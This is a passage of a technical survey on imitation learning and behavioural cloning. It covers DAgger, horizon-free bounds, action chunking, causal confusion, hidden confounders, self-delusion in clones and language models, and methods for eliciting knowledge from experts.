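Ross and colleagues proved that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to the horizon, at least one clone makes errors in its own rollouts at close to the rate of the best single policy on all the data. If that rate is small, the clone's performance gap with the expert grows only linearly with the horizon. If no available policy can fit both the expert's normal driving and the recoveries, more rounds will not help. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, a condition neural networks generally do not meet.

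In the kart game, each round added about 1,000 labelled images from one lap. After 15 rounds, the clone never fell off the track. A clone trained with an earlier method that mixed several policies at random still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. In Mario, the best DAgger clone travelled an average of 3,030 units on stages about 4,250 units long, so it still often failed to finish.

DAgger helped much less with reading handwritten words one letter at a time, where each guess feeds into the next, raising accuracy from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent. The previous guess was only a small part of the input, and the rest was an image of the letter, which no mistake could change. Errors therefore compound more when more of what the clone observes results from its own actions.

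A log cannot replace the third step, because it contains the expert's actions only in situations the expert reached. DAgger needs an expert who is still available and can judge situations the clone got into. The Mario experiment used 5,000 labels a round for 20 rounds, which is easy for a planning program but a lot of work for a person. A person also has to say how to steer while the car does something else, without the feedback a driver normally gets. The clone must also run while it is still bad enough to get into trouble, which is harmless in a video game but dangerous in an aircraft.

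### Counting runs instead of steps

The quadratic bound became a standard argument for methods like DAgger. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the bound is too pessimistic for an important group of problems.

An error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean that the clone takes one wrong action in one run out of ten, or that it gets every action wrong in one run out of a thousand. In the first case, a tenth of the runs can go badly, and the excess cost can be as high as 10. In the second, only a thousandth of the runs can go badly, and the excess cost is at most 0.1. The classical bound has to allow for the first case because ε is the same in both.

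Foster and colleagues therefore look at the probability p that a run contains any disagreement. The excess cost is at most p times the maximum cost of a run. p is the same whether the expert or the clone is in control, because the two behave identically up to the first disagreement. An estimate of p from the expert's log therefore applies directly to the clone's rollouts.

A simple case shows why training makes p small. Let Π be a finite set of candidate policies that each give a single action, and suppose that it includes the expert's. The learner picks a candidate that matches all n runs in the log. A candidate that would disagree with the expert in a fraction p of runs has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn), of matching all n by luck. The chance that any candidate this bad survives is therefore at most |Π|·e^(−pn), where |Π| is the number of candidates. Setting this equal to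 a small number δ gives

p = log(|Π|/δ) / n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the candidate the learner chooses disagrees with the expert in at most this fraction p of runs. The formula for p does not include the horizon, so with a million candidates, 1,000 logged runs and δ = 0.05, p is about 0.017 whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

The general result also covers policies that choose at random, and it uses the log-probability objective from the previous section. Adding up the log-probabilities of the expert's actions over a run gives the log-probability of the whole run, apart from terms that depend only on the world and are the same for every policy. A network that maximises this objective is therefore fitting the distribution of whole runs. Foster and colleagues measure how far the clone's distribution P is from the expert's distribution Q by the squared Hellinger distance,

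D² = Σ (√P(run) − √Q(run))²,

which is 0 if the two are identical and 2 if they have no runs in common. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2·log(|Π|/δ) / n.

If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, the clone loses at most 4R·D² in reward, where R is the most reward a run can earn. If a task gives a reward of 1 only for success, R = 1 and the horizon H does not appear in the bound. If every step can earn 1, then R = H and, for a given D, the bound grows linearly with H. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall, adjusted for the length of the run, did not grow with the horizon.

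The strongest assumption is that the expert's policy is in Π. This was plausible in those tests because the expert was a program trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. For a human pilot, no one can be sure that any setting of a network's weights reproduces the pilot's policy, and no setting will if the pilot used information missing from the log.

The clone must also use one policy, or at least shared weights, throughout the run. With a separate policy for each step, log|Π| grows with the horizon, and the bound is again quadratic in the horizon when every step can earn a reward. If the expert varies its actions in the same situation, the error falls in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

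Under these assumptions, DAgger has no general advantage. Foster and colleagues constructed a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which the expert can easily recover from any mistake. They proved that no method can reduce the loss below the order of H/n on this problem, even by querying the expert during training. They add that interactive methods may still help in practice, for example when the expert's policy is outside Π. The kart experiment was probably such a case, since a linear formula applied to a 25-by-19-pixel image can hardly reproduce a person's steering.

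*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) finds a further limit by replacing the Hellinger distance with the KL divergence, which is unbounded and heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to something the expert does. By this measure, the error due to limited data has to grow in proportion to H·log|Π|/n, even if all the steps share one policy. Whether the horizon matters therefore depends partly on how one measures the distance between clone and expert.

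*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers experts whose actions are sometimes recorded wrongly. In one example, the expert always chooses action 0, but some of its actions are wrongly recorded as 1. The clone occasionally does choose 1. These mistakes would stand out against a clean log, but here they look like labelling errors, so the clone can seem close to the expert while the real distance between their whole runs grows with the horizon. The paper favours on-policy distillation, in which the expert gives feedback on the learner's own runs, as in DAgger.

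### When actions are continuous

Counting disagreements works for discrete actions such as chess moves and words, but not for joystick positions, where even 3.141 and 3.142 count as different. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a learner can estimate a smooth function to within about 1/n from n samples and still almost never match its exact value. Every run then contains a disagreement, so p equals 1 and the bound gives no guarantee. How well the clone performs depends instead on whether its small errors stay small during the run.

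If an error grows by 5 per cent at each step, one millimetre becomes 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200. Errors can be expected to grow like this in an unstable system, such as a pole balanced on a cart. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that they can also do so in a stable system, where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially whether the expert is acting or the controls are left untouched. They constructed a set of problems on which a learner can achieve an average error of order εₙ on the expert's runs after n demonstrations. But any smooth policy that gives one action for each state will, on at least one of these problems, have an error of at least a constant times 1.05^H·εₙ, up to a fixed ceiling, when it acts alone for H steps.

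The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own expert. Each expert's policy is safe in its own world but would destabilise the other, and the log does not contain enough information to tell which world it came from. A clone that follows the log closely destabilises one of the worlds. A clone that sent no control signal would be safe in both, but it would not be imitating either expert. In a simulation of such a system, sending no control signal eventually gave smaller errors than every learned policy.

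The result holds however the learner uses the log, so it also applies to methods that infer the expert's goals, provided they produce a smooth policy of this kind and do not experiment in the world. If the system may be unstable, the growth is unavoidable for every kind of policy trained only on the expert's runs. However, ordinary cloning avoids it if the expert's runs are spread out enough to cover the nearby situations that a slightly wrong clone would reach.

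#### Chunks of actions and deliberate disturbances

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analysed two remedies that robotics engineers already used. One is action chunking, in which the clone looks once, predicts a sequence of actions and carries them out before looking again. The exponential growth comes from the clone reacting badly to its own errors, and while it is not reacting, a stable system shrinks those errors by itself. They prove that with long enough chunks, the error in a rollout is at most a constant times the error on the expert's runs, however long the rollout is. Fairly short chunks can be enough, but predicting several actions and using only the first does not remove the exponential growth.

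Chunking needs a system that is stable without correction. Many robot arms are, because a fast low-level controller moves the arm to whatever position the clone outputs. A pole balanced on a cart falls over during a long chunk.

For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the controls in some demonstrations while recording the action the expert intended. The data then include the expert's recoveries from small errors. The engineer should also keep some runs without noise, because the noise shifts the expert's path and a clone trained only on noisy runs reproduces the shift. The method requires the expert's control to be stable and the dynamics to be smooth. Unlike DAgger, it collects all its data before training, and the expert never has to judge the clone's mistakes. On a simulated running robot, it did about as well as DAgger-style methods.

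*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation on robot-arm tasks. It compared chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. It also tried picking the delay at random at each step. The figures are percentages of successful attempts.

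| Simulated tasks | One action from the latest observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On the Libero tasks, when it acted on an old observation, a robot that looked at every step did about as well as one working in chunks. Lazzati and colleagues explain that an older observation predates the clone's latest errors and so looks more like those in the log. Delays also help the clone copy people who pause, for example to check their grip on a drawer handle, because the current image does not show how long the pause has lasted.

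On Tool Hang, a fixed delay recovered only half the benefit. A chunking network learns to predict the same action from many earlier observations, and Lazzati and colleagues argue that using all of these works like averaging several models. The success of random delays supports this.

In the worst case, a clone that uses only the latest observation can provably multiply its error by about 2^H over H steps. Choosing actions in chunks of k steps, or from an observation k steps old, reduces this factor to about (k + 1)^(H/k). For 100 steps and k = 10, the factor is still about 26 billion, so the theorem explains why old observations help but gives no useful guarantee about a particular robot. It also assumes that the clone can predict the expert's actions accurately from the older observation.

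Another option is to divide each control into bands, as the 1992 flight researchers did, so that exact agreement becomes possible again. This rounding introduces its own errors. Cao and Xie (2026) proved in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that the effect of these errors grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the policy satisfies a smoothness condition.

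The effect of a clone's errors also depends on the low-level controller that moves the robot to the positions the clone outputs. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) finds that a stiff, lightly damped controller amplifies these errors more than a soft, heavily damped one. An engineer who compares controller settings only by how well the clone predicts held-out actions can therefore choose the wrong settings.

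### Asking before acting

DAgger collects the expert's corrections after the clone has made mistakes, so it relies on being able to start again. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) consider a setting that never restarts, as when a driver has only one car. Their imitator asks the expert before doing anything the expert might not do.

The imitator starts with a list of possible policies for the expert and a prior weight for each. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the expert acts. At each step, it considers every policy whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it by weight. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these policies gives that action. Suppose it is considering two policies, one that gives 70 per cent to turning left and 30 to turning right, and another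 that gives 50 to each. The imitator turns left with probability 50 per cent, turns right with probability 30 per cent, and lets the expert decide with the remaining 20 per cent.

As long as the expert's true policy is among those the imitator takes seriously, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action itself than the expert would be. If it asks the expert with probability θ, then even counting the expert's answers, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely as under the expert. As θ shrinks, whole sequences of events also stay close to what the expert would have caused. Cohen and colleagues prove that an event sufficiently unlikely under the expert remains unlikely under the imitator, and an event the expert would never cause keeps a probability of zero.

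The true policy stays in consideration throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. A small α is therefore safer, but it makes the imitator consider more policies and ask more often. The limit on asking is

E[ Σₜ θₜ³ ] ≤ |A|·α⁻³·(24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. The questions become rarer but need not stop. The bound allows their total number to grow with the two-thirds power of time.

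In a simulated example, the expert is a travel agent who chooses four features of a restaurant for each of three clients, and clients leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator considered 531,441 possible policies, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it queried the agent about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. In five-eighths of the steps, no client wanted a restaurant, so the imitator queried the agent in about 4 per cent of the remaining steps.

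The theorem guarantees far less than this. If every policy starts with the same weight, the right-hand side of the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to help plan the agent's working week. The guarantee about rare events is also weak. With these numbers, the theorem rules out an event being certain under the imitator only if its probability under the expert is below e^(−10¹⁹). Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α and w disappointing and do not know whether it can be improved. Like Foster and colleagues, they also assume that the expert's true policy is among the candidates, and accept that this is often unrealistic for a computer model of a person.

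Experiments with learned imitators use rougher measures of uncertainty. Cohen and colleagues describe a system by Menda and others (2019) that hands control to the expert when several separately trained imitators disagree. They also describe one by Hoque and others (2021), designed for people who often find it easier to answer several questions in a row than to be interrupted constantly. Once this system starts asking, it continues until its estimated error is well below the level that made it start. It needs more answers in total but interrupts the expert less often.

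## What the log leaves out: hidden information and mistaken causes

The learning program found a rule in the 1992 flight logs that an airspeed above 127 knots means full thrust. This reverses cause and effect, because the aircraft flies fast when the pilot has opened the throttle. An autopilot that relied on this rule alone would not open the throttle until the aircraft reached a speed that requires an open throttle. The logging method encouraged this mistake because every control movement produced an entry, so each stick movement during fast, full-throttle flight added another example of high speed with full thrust. Heavy pruning does not reliably remove such a rule, since many examples can support it.

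The researchers admitted that the log also left out the point on the runway that the pilots aimed for when landing. A pilot aiming at different points on two approaches with the same readings would have good reason to move the stick differently, and nothing in the log would explain the difference.

A clone can go wrong because a logged variable predicts the expert's action without causing it, or because the expert acted on a hidden variable. The horizon-free guarantee of Foster and colleagues does not apply when the expert acted on a hidden variable.

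### Predictors that are not causes

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) shows how a clone can mistake an effect for a cause, using the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the camera films the dashboard as well as the road, the clone can learn to brake when the light is on. If the dashboard is covered, the clone has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead, and it drives better even though it has less information.

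Suppose the driver brakes once in 300 frames of video, for 30 frames, and the car's brake indicator light turns on and off one frame after the brake. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after it ends, so it matches the driver's action in 99.3 per cent of frames. On the road, a car following this rule never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car brakes. More data can help, since every new stop adds a frame in which the driver brakes and the light is off. But if the recorder saves each image just after the driver acts, the light matches the brake in every frame. The rules "brake for pedestrians" and "brake when the light is on" then fit the log equally well, however long it is, even though the second rule would still never stop the car.

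De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They gave some clones the expert's previous action as an extra input, which in the games was a small symbol on the screen. Other clones had the same network and demonstrations but not this input. All the clones predicted held-out actions almost perfectly. As the log grew, the clones without the extra input approached the expert's score, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the clone with the extra input predicted the expert's moves better than the clone without it but played worse.

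The same thing happens without a planted clue. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and others (2019) that compared two clones in the driving game GTA V, where only one clone had a record of the car's recent path. That clone predicted the expert better but drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions to the other's 3.4, though collision counts varied a lot. A car's recent path shows what the driver was just doing, and drivers mostly keep doing it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as widespread among clones that use past observations.

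To repair a confused clone, an engineer has to find out which inputs influence the expert. With *n* inputs, there are 2ⁿ possible subsets. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network that can act on any subset, then tried different subsets in rollouts and favoured those that scored well. On the two control tasks, this identified the true causes within tens of runs. They also tried asking the expert about the situations where the subsets disagreed most, which worked on the control tasks but not on the Atari games. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, detect inputs that do not influence the expert by choosing where each run starts. Their method does not need scores or further answers from the expert. Each of these methods adds information that an ordinary log does not contain.

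A related problem arose in a recent robot experiment, reported in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026). The experiment starts with a large trained policy whose weights stay fixed. When the policy is about to fail, a person takes over, and a small network learns from these takeovers to correct the policy's actions. If the policy proposes action *b* and the person does *h*, the network has to learn the correction *h* − *b*. If the network is also shown *b*, as seems natural, it can produce the −*b* part by copying its input, but it still has to learn *h*, the person's entire action. Guo and colleagues prove that the network's task is then identical to cloning the person from scratch, whatever the data.

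In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the large policy alone succeeded in 57.5 per cent of attempts. Corrections from a network that did not receive *b* raised success to 95 per cent, while corrections from one that did lowered it to 40 per cent. Guo and colleagues prove that no amount of data removes the shortcut, but their theorem does not show that the network must learn the person's action badly. The harm comes from training a small network on a few takeovers to do a job that the large policy had already failed at.

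### A clone that takes its own guess as evidence

Even a clone that uses only real causes will lack some of them. Bratko noted that the operator's current goal is always missing. Two students who tried to program their own pole-balancing skill noticed a similar gap. Their program had only the current values of four variables, but when they balanced the pole by hand, they also relied on how long a variable had been moving in the same direction.

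An obvious remedy is to give the clone some history, as Bratko did with the previous push, because an expert's past actions are good clues to the expert's goal. In a rollout, however, the history contains the clone's own actions instead of the expert's.

Suppose that a signal tells the expert at the start of each run whether left or right is correct, and that the expert follows it on 90 per cent of steps. The log contains the expert's actions but not the signal. On the first step, the clone can only choose at random. If the expert's first action was left, the signal was left with probability 0.9, so the chance that the next action is also left is

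0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

After two lefts, the probability that the expert goes left again is 0.89. These are the best possible predictions of the expert, and even a log of a million runs would not improve them. But when the clone acts alone, it chooses its first direction at random. If it happens to go left, it goes left again with probability 0.82, as if its first move were evidence about the signal. Its choices have no connection with the signal, so it is correct half the time, compared with 90 per cent for the expert.

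Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion and show that it can persist despite feedback. In their example, one of five slot machines pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which machine is best and picks it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent. The clone is given all these figures but not told which machine is best. Suppose it picks machine 3 at random and wins nothing. The loss alone would cut the odds that machine 3 is best to a third. But an expert would be six times as likely to pick machine 3 if it were the best, and the clone counts its own pick as evidence of the same kind. The probability it assigns to machine 3 being best therefore rises from 20 per cent to 33, when it should have fallen to 8. Each further loss on machine 3 doubles its odds again relative to any other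 machine.

Ortega and colleagues ran 20 rounds three times. In two of the runs, the clone settled on a wrong machine. In one of these it played the same losing machine 19 times. The correction is to leave the clone's own choices out of the evidence. If θ is the hidden variable, *a* the action and *o* what follows, the two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

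The symbol do(a) means that the clone set the action itself, so the action is not evidence of what the expert knew. With the second formula, the clone tried more machines and ended up mostly on the best one in all three runs.

To use the second formula, the engineer has to know what the hidden variable is and how it affects the expert. Without that knowledge, the clone can still learn the right behaviour if the expert says what to do during the clone's own runs, as in DAgger. Ortega and colleagues argue that an ordinary log cannot replace the expert here, even if it contains every possible sequence of events. When the clone departs from one logged run, another that begins with the clone's action may not be a valid substitute, because the signal may have been different in that run. The rest of the run would then show what follows when the expert had a good reason for the action.

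### When the missing information can be repaired

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) examines when a clone can match the expert's results without the expert's information. In its main example, a drone films motorway traffic from above. It records the speed and position of the cars, but not the tail light that a driver can see on the car in front.

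In a simplified case, the driver has only two actions to choose from. The right one depends on both the traffic and the light, and the light is on half the time in every traffic situation. The driver always chooses correctly and earns a reward of 1. In the drone's log, each action occurs half the time in every traffic situation, so the clone chooses at random and earns 0.5 on average. No policy based on the traffic alone can do better.

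On a second, hypothetical motorway, drivers choose at random and both actions are equally good. The drone would record the same log, but here the clone does as well as the drivers. However much of this data the engineer collects, they cannot tell which motorway it came from. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a general test. If two possible worlds produce the same log and no single policy matches the expert's results in both, the log and the assumptions behind it cannot guarantee a successful copy.

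The engineer therefore needs assumptions about causes, drawn as a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the simplest favourable case, the clone can observe everything that directly influences the expert's action. Zhang and colleagues give a condition for cases where it cannot, which uses the diagram with the arrows leading out of the action removed. The clone can match the expert's results, whatever the exact probabilities, if and only if some set of its inputs blocks every remaining path between the action and the result. Once those inputs are known, the expert's choice helps predict the result only through the effects of the action itself. The tail light breaks this condition because it affects both the driver's choice and which choice is right. If it affected only the driver's choice, the clone could safely ignore it.

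A clone may also have to ignore something it can see. In one simulation, the tail light influenced both the driver and a car on the left, and the weather influenced both the left car's braking and the result. A clone that used only the speed of the car in front matched the driver's results almost exactly, with a distance of 0.002 between the two distributions of reward. When a clone also used the left car's braking, the distance was 0.29. Because the braking depends on both the light and the weather, using it creates a misleading link between the driver's choice and the weather.

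Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, apply a version of this condition to simulated robots that walk through mazes. In one maze, the expert knows which way its body faces, while the clone has a compass that a hidden wind disturbs. Clones trained on every input, including the compass, almost never reached the goal once the wind changed. Clones trained with the new methods, which leave out such inputs, succeeded on average 90 per cent as often as the expert. Even with the right inputs, plain cloning reached 89 per cent of the expert's success rate in a medium maze and 71 per cent in a large one, because its errors compounded, so the best methods also trained the clone in the maze. The researchers knew what caused what because they had built the simulations, but an engineer with a real robot may not know this.

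When the expert is a program, the engineer can limit what it knows. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) did this in the driving simulator CARLA, where the demonstrations usually come from a program with perfect knowledge of the simulated town. That program brakes for pedestrians hidden from the clone's camera and judges gaps from exact speeds. The researchers removed from the program's inputs any road users and traffic lights outside the camera's view, and made it slow down at night and in heavy rain. The program drove as well as before. Training a clone on the same amount of this new driving raised its score from 22.5 to 34.1 on long routes, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on a set of short routes.

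The program also had its full route, while the clone had only the next target point and sometimes steered straight at it regardless of traffic. Changing how the network handled the target raised the long-route score to 40.7, and adding the previous and following targets raised it to 42.1, though that second gain is within the variation between training runs. The engineers could supply part of the missing goal because the expert's route was stored in a computer.

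Sometimes the clone can find out what it is missing. A driver who knows the road is icy has an advantage at first, but other drivers will soon feel the car slide. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study cases where the hidden variable stays fixed during a run and later observations reveal it. They prove that a clone can eventually match the expert's average performance if it can recover from its early mistakes and trains on its own runs. It can do this training with the expert's corrections, as in DAgger, or by comparing its runs with the expert's. The result would not cover the tail light, which keeps changing and leaves no trace in the drone's log.

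Cloning from logs has no such guarantee. Swamy and colleagues tested clones on a five-armed slot machine whose feedback was sometimes wrong. The clone that trained on its own runs matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. The clone trained on logs matched the expert in some settings, but in others it repeated its first guess for 2,000 steps and was right only a fifth of the time. A small change in how often the expert erred could make it fail. In a simulated running task, the expert knew the target speed, while the clone knew only whether it was too fast or too slow. Giving the clone the last five steps of history made ordinary cloning worse but did little harm to DAgger.

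Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, are more hopeful about repairs that use histories. They distinguish variables that only the expert can see from noise hidden from both expert and clone. This noise can disturb observations and actions together, creating a false link between them. They use the earlier part of each run as an instrument, a variable that helps separate the expert's real response from the noise. They prove a limit on how far the clone can fall short of the expert, but do not prove that the shortfall disappears.

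### Language models trained by better-informed writers

A person who writes an example answer to train a language model may have looked up a date or remembered a conversation. The training data includes the question and the answer but not the source. Ortega and colleagues point out that the model's own words can then mislead it, just as its own choice of slot machine can. If it writes a guess that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, it may then treat that sentence as if it came from someone who had read the menu.

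Fine-tuning on such answers can also teach a model to guess. If a thousand training answers each give a date that the model has no way of knowing, it can still learn to answer similar questions with a confident date. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) argues this and recommends limiting the facts in training answers to those the model already knows. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compared cloning with other possible causes of false answers and found that interference between similar facts was a main cause. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same about a place with a code for a name did not cause these mistakes. Losing facts the model once had is a different kind of error from guessing facts it never knew, so the two explanations may both be right.

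Some recent training methods create the gap in knowledge deliberately. In on-policy self-distillation, a model writes a solution, and a copy of it that can see a reference solution acts as its teacher. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model on partial solutions that had gone wrong. The teacher reached the right answer 77 per cent of the time and the student 37 per cent. With an unrelated reference, the teacher's rate was 32 per cent, so its advantage came from the content of the reference.

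Unlike a clone trained on logs, this student practises on its own runs, but the question and its own writing still may not reveal what the reference said. *Overcoming Scaling Limits* proves that, under one common training loss, the student can do no better than match the teacher's average over all the references the teacher might have seen, which can leave the student less certain. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) studies the reverse form of that loss and finds that the student can become as confident as its teacher without having the teacher's evidence. In *DAPD* (2026), giving both sides of the comparison a complete solution reduced this false confidence without reducing performance. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reports that the same extra information harmed models that reason at length before answering, which learned to skip a necessary stage of reasoning, but helped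 models trained simply to follow instructions.

Language-model agents that work through long tasks also depend on text they wrote earlier. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models do worse when their own past errors remain in their context, and that telling them to check their work does not fully solve this. Ortega's argument predicts such an effect, though a model could also be copying its errors for other reasons. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped considerably, but in that task the older turns contained nothing it still needed.

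## Asking the expert

If the point on the runway a pilot was aiming for is missing from a flight log, an engineer can ask her, and she can probably name it. She can also say what she would do after an engine failure, even if none of her logged flights had one. But if the engineer asks how she judges the moment to flare, she may have no answer or give a wrong one. How much an engineer can learn by asking depends on how well experts can report what guides them, and psychologists have long disagreed about how well they can.

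### Interviews, thinking aloud and past incidents

Builders of expert systems such as MYCIN usually asked experts for if-then rules. A program called an inference engine applied the rules to the facts of a case, added the results to those facts, and repeated this until no rule produced anything new. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such a program applies its rules consistently, whereas a person may make mistakes, but that people have to supply both the rules and the data.

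Engineers now use similar interviews to build language-model agents. For *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs* (2026), researchers interviewed one expert in simulation software and one in data visualisation, and turned their rules into Python functions for the agent. The experts stated rules that needed no interpretation. People learn much of chart design through words, so these experts probably had an easier task than a pilot explaining the flare.

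An expert who states a rule in an interview may be making that generalisation for the first time. Thinking aloud avoids this by having people say what is on their mind while they work. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, set out when such reports are reliable. In their model, people can report what they are attending to, which they hold in a short-term memory with room for perhaps four items. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head can report the intermediate result 315, because they have to keep it in mind. They cannot report how they know that 3 plus 4 is 7, because they retrieve the answer from long-term memory in one step.

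Reports are most reliable when people speak during the task or immediately after it, and describe one particular occasion. Thinking aloud may slow them down slightly, but it should not change how they do the task. Asking them to explain themselves can change it, because they have to attend to things they would normally ignore. Leading questions are also risky. If an interviewer asks a pilot whether she was trying to hold a steady rate of descent, she can say yes without remembering anything. Her report is better evidence if she mentions the rate of descent unprompted.

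People who are working hard tend to stop talking, so a pilot in a strong crosswind may say nothing useful. An interviewer can instead ask her about a past event. Ericsson and Simon describe the critical incident technique, which Flanagan published in 1954. Interviewers asked pilots returning from combat to recall an occasion when they had felt badly disoriented and describe what they had seen, heard or felt that brought it on. In the later critical decision method, the interviewer takes an expert through one difficult incident several times, first to establish the order of events, then to ask what she noticed at each decision, what her goal was and what else she considered. These interviews rely on long-term memory, so the expert may fail to remember an event or recall the wrong one, but she doesn't have to offer a theory.

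### Correcting a program one case at a time

Compton and Jansen introduced a method called ripple-down rules in 1988. The program acts, and when it goes wrong, the expert stops it and points out what is different about this case, without having to state a complete rule. In *Acquiring Control Knowledge from Examples Using Ripple-down Rules and Machine learning*, Shiraz and Sammut applied the method to the flight plan from the 1992 autopilot experiment, with separate rules for each of the four controls.

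Each control starts with a default rule, which is usually to do nothing. The aircraft stands on the runway until the trainer pauses the simulation and adds a rule for full throttle. It then rolls along the runway without taking off, so the trainer adds rules for the flaps and the stick. One trainer's finished rules for this stage also include an exception that makes the aircraft level out near 2,000 feet. Under the method, the trainer would have added it like this:

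1. The aircraft is climbing with its nose 10 to 11 degrees up, and the active rule for the stick is to pull back gently. It is about to climb past 2,000 feet, so the trainer pauses the flight.
2. The program displays the current readings beside those from the cornerstone case, which is the situation that led someone to write the active rule.
3. The program lists the differences between the two. The trainer picks altitude, and uses a slider to show where the stick should be.
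4. The program adds an exception to the active rule: above 1,970 feet, push the stick forward.

The program checks an exception only when the conditions of the rule above it hold, so this correction cannot affect cases that other rules handle. It also doesn't change the result for the cornerstone case, because the new condition is false there. But it could give the wrong result in other cases that the old rule got right, such as a later climb that is meant to continue above 1,970 feet. The trainer would then have to notice the mistake and add another exception.

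Trainers who could not say what was wrong could fly that part of the flight themselves, and a learning program would derive rules from the recording. Three postgraduate students, including Shiraz, built autopilots this way, and all three autopilots completed the flight. The totals below are sums over the seven stages.

| Trainer | Pauses | Rules from corrections | Rules from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
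| First | 95 | 108 | 131 |
| Second | 117 | 145 | 64 |
| Third | 45 | 84 | 13 |

No trainer needed a demonstration for take-off. Bain and Sammut describe landing as much harder to put into words, though not every trainer found it so. The first trainer got 30 of 49 landing rules from demonstrations, while the second got all 16 from corrections. The totals also differ partly because one trainer tried to cover every state the aircraft might reach, while another wanted only to complete this flight.

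### Rating what each control does

An engineer can also ask the expert about the machine instead of about the expert's own decisions. Stirling did this in a 1995 method called CHURPS (Compressed Heuristic Universal Reaction Planners). The expert rates how directly each control affects each goal, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1. Bain and Sammut give an example with five controls and three quantities to keep on target.

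| Quantity | Effect of A | Effect of B | Effect of C | Effect of D | Effect of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |

Suppose all three quantities are close to their targets and the operator wants to double Y. This is a large change, so the program chooses C, the control with the most effect on Y. C also disturbs Z slightly, so the program adds Z to its list of quantities to correct. For a small correction, it prefers a control other than the strongest one. A would disturb X, so the program chooses B. The plan is then to control Y with C and Z with B.

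A skilled operator has no time to reason like this at every moment. Stirling therefore ran the planner in advance for every combination of zero, small and large deviations from the targets, and for every combination of broken controls. C4.5, the program used to build the 1992 autopilots, compressed the resulting plans into decision trees. During operation, a tree selects the control and a conventional feedback controller sets how far it moves.

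CHURPS controlled a simulated steel-rolling mill and the simulated aircraft from the 1992 experiment. Bain and Sammut report that its controllers were smoother and more robust than behavioural clones, though they give no measurements. CHURPS also needed much more help from the expert, who had to fill in the ratings and define the goals precisely. The 1992 pilots knew only where to start the left turn and which headings would complete it, whereas CHURPS needed somebody to specify a roll of 25 degrees, give or take 2, along with ranges for pitch, airspeed and rate of climb.

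An engineer can check the expert's ratings by moving each control and measuring what happens. The ratings also let the program plan for failures that don't appear in any log. But CHURPS uses the expert's knowledge of the aircraft to build a different way of flying it, so the resulting controller may not make the same decisions as the expert.

### A week of writing programs

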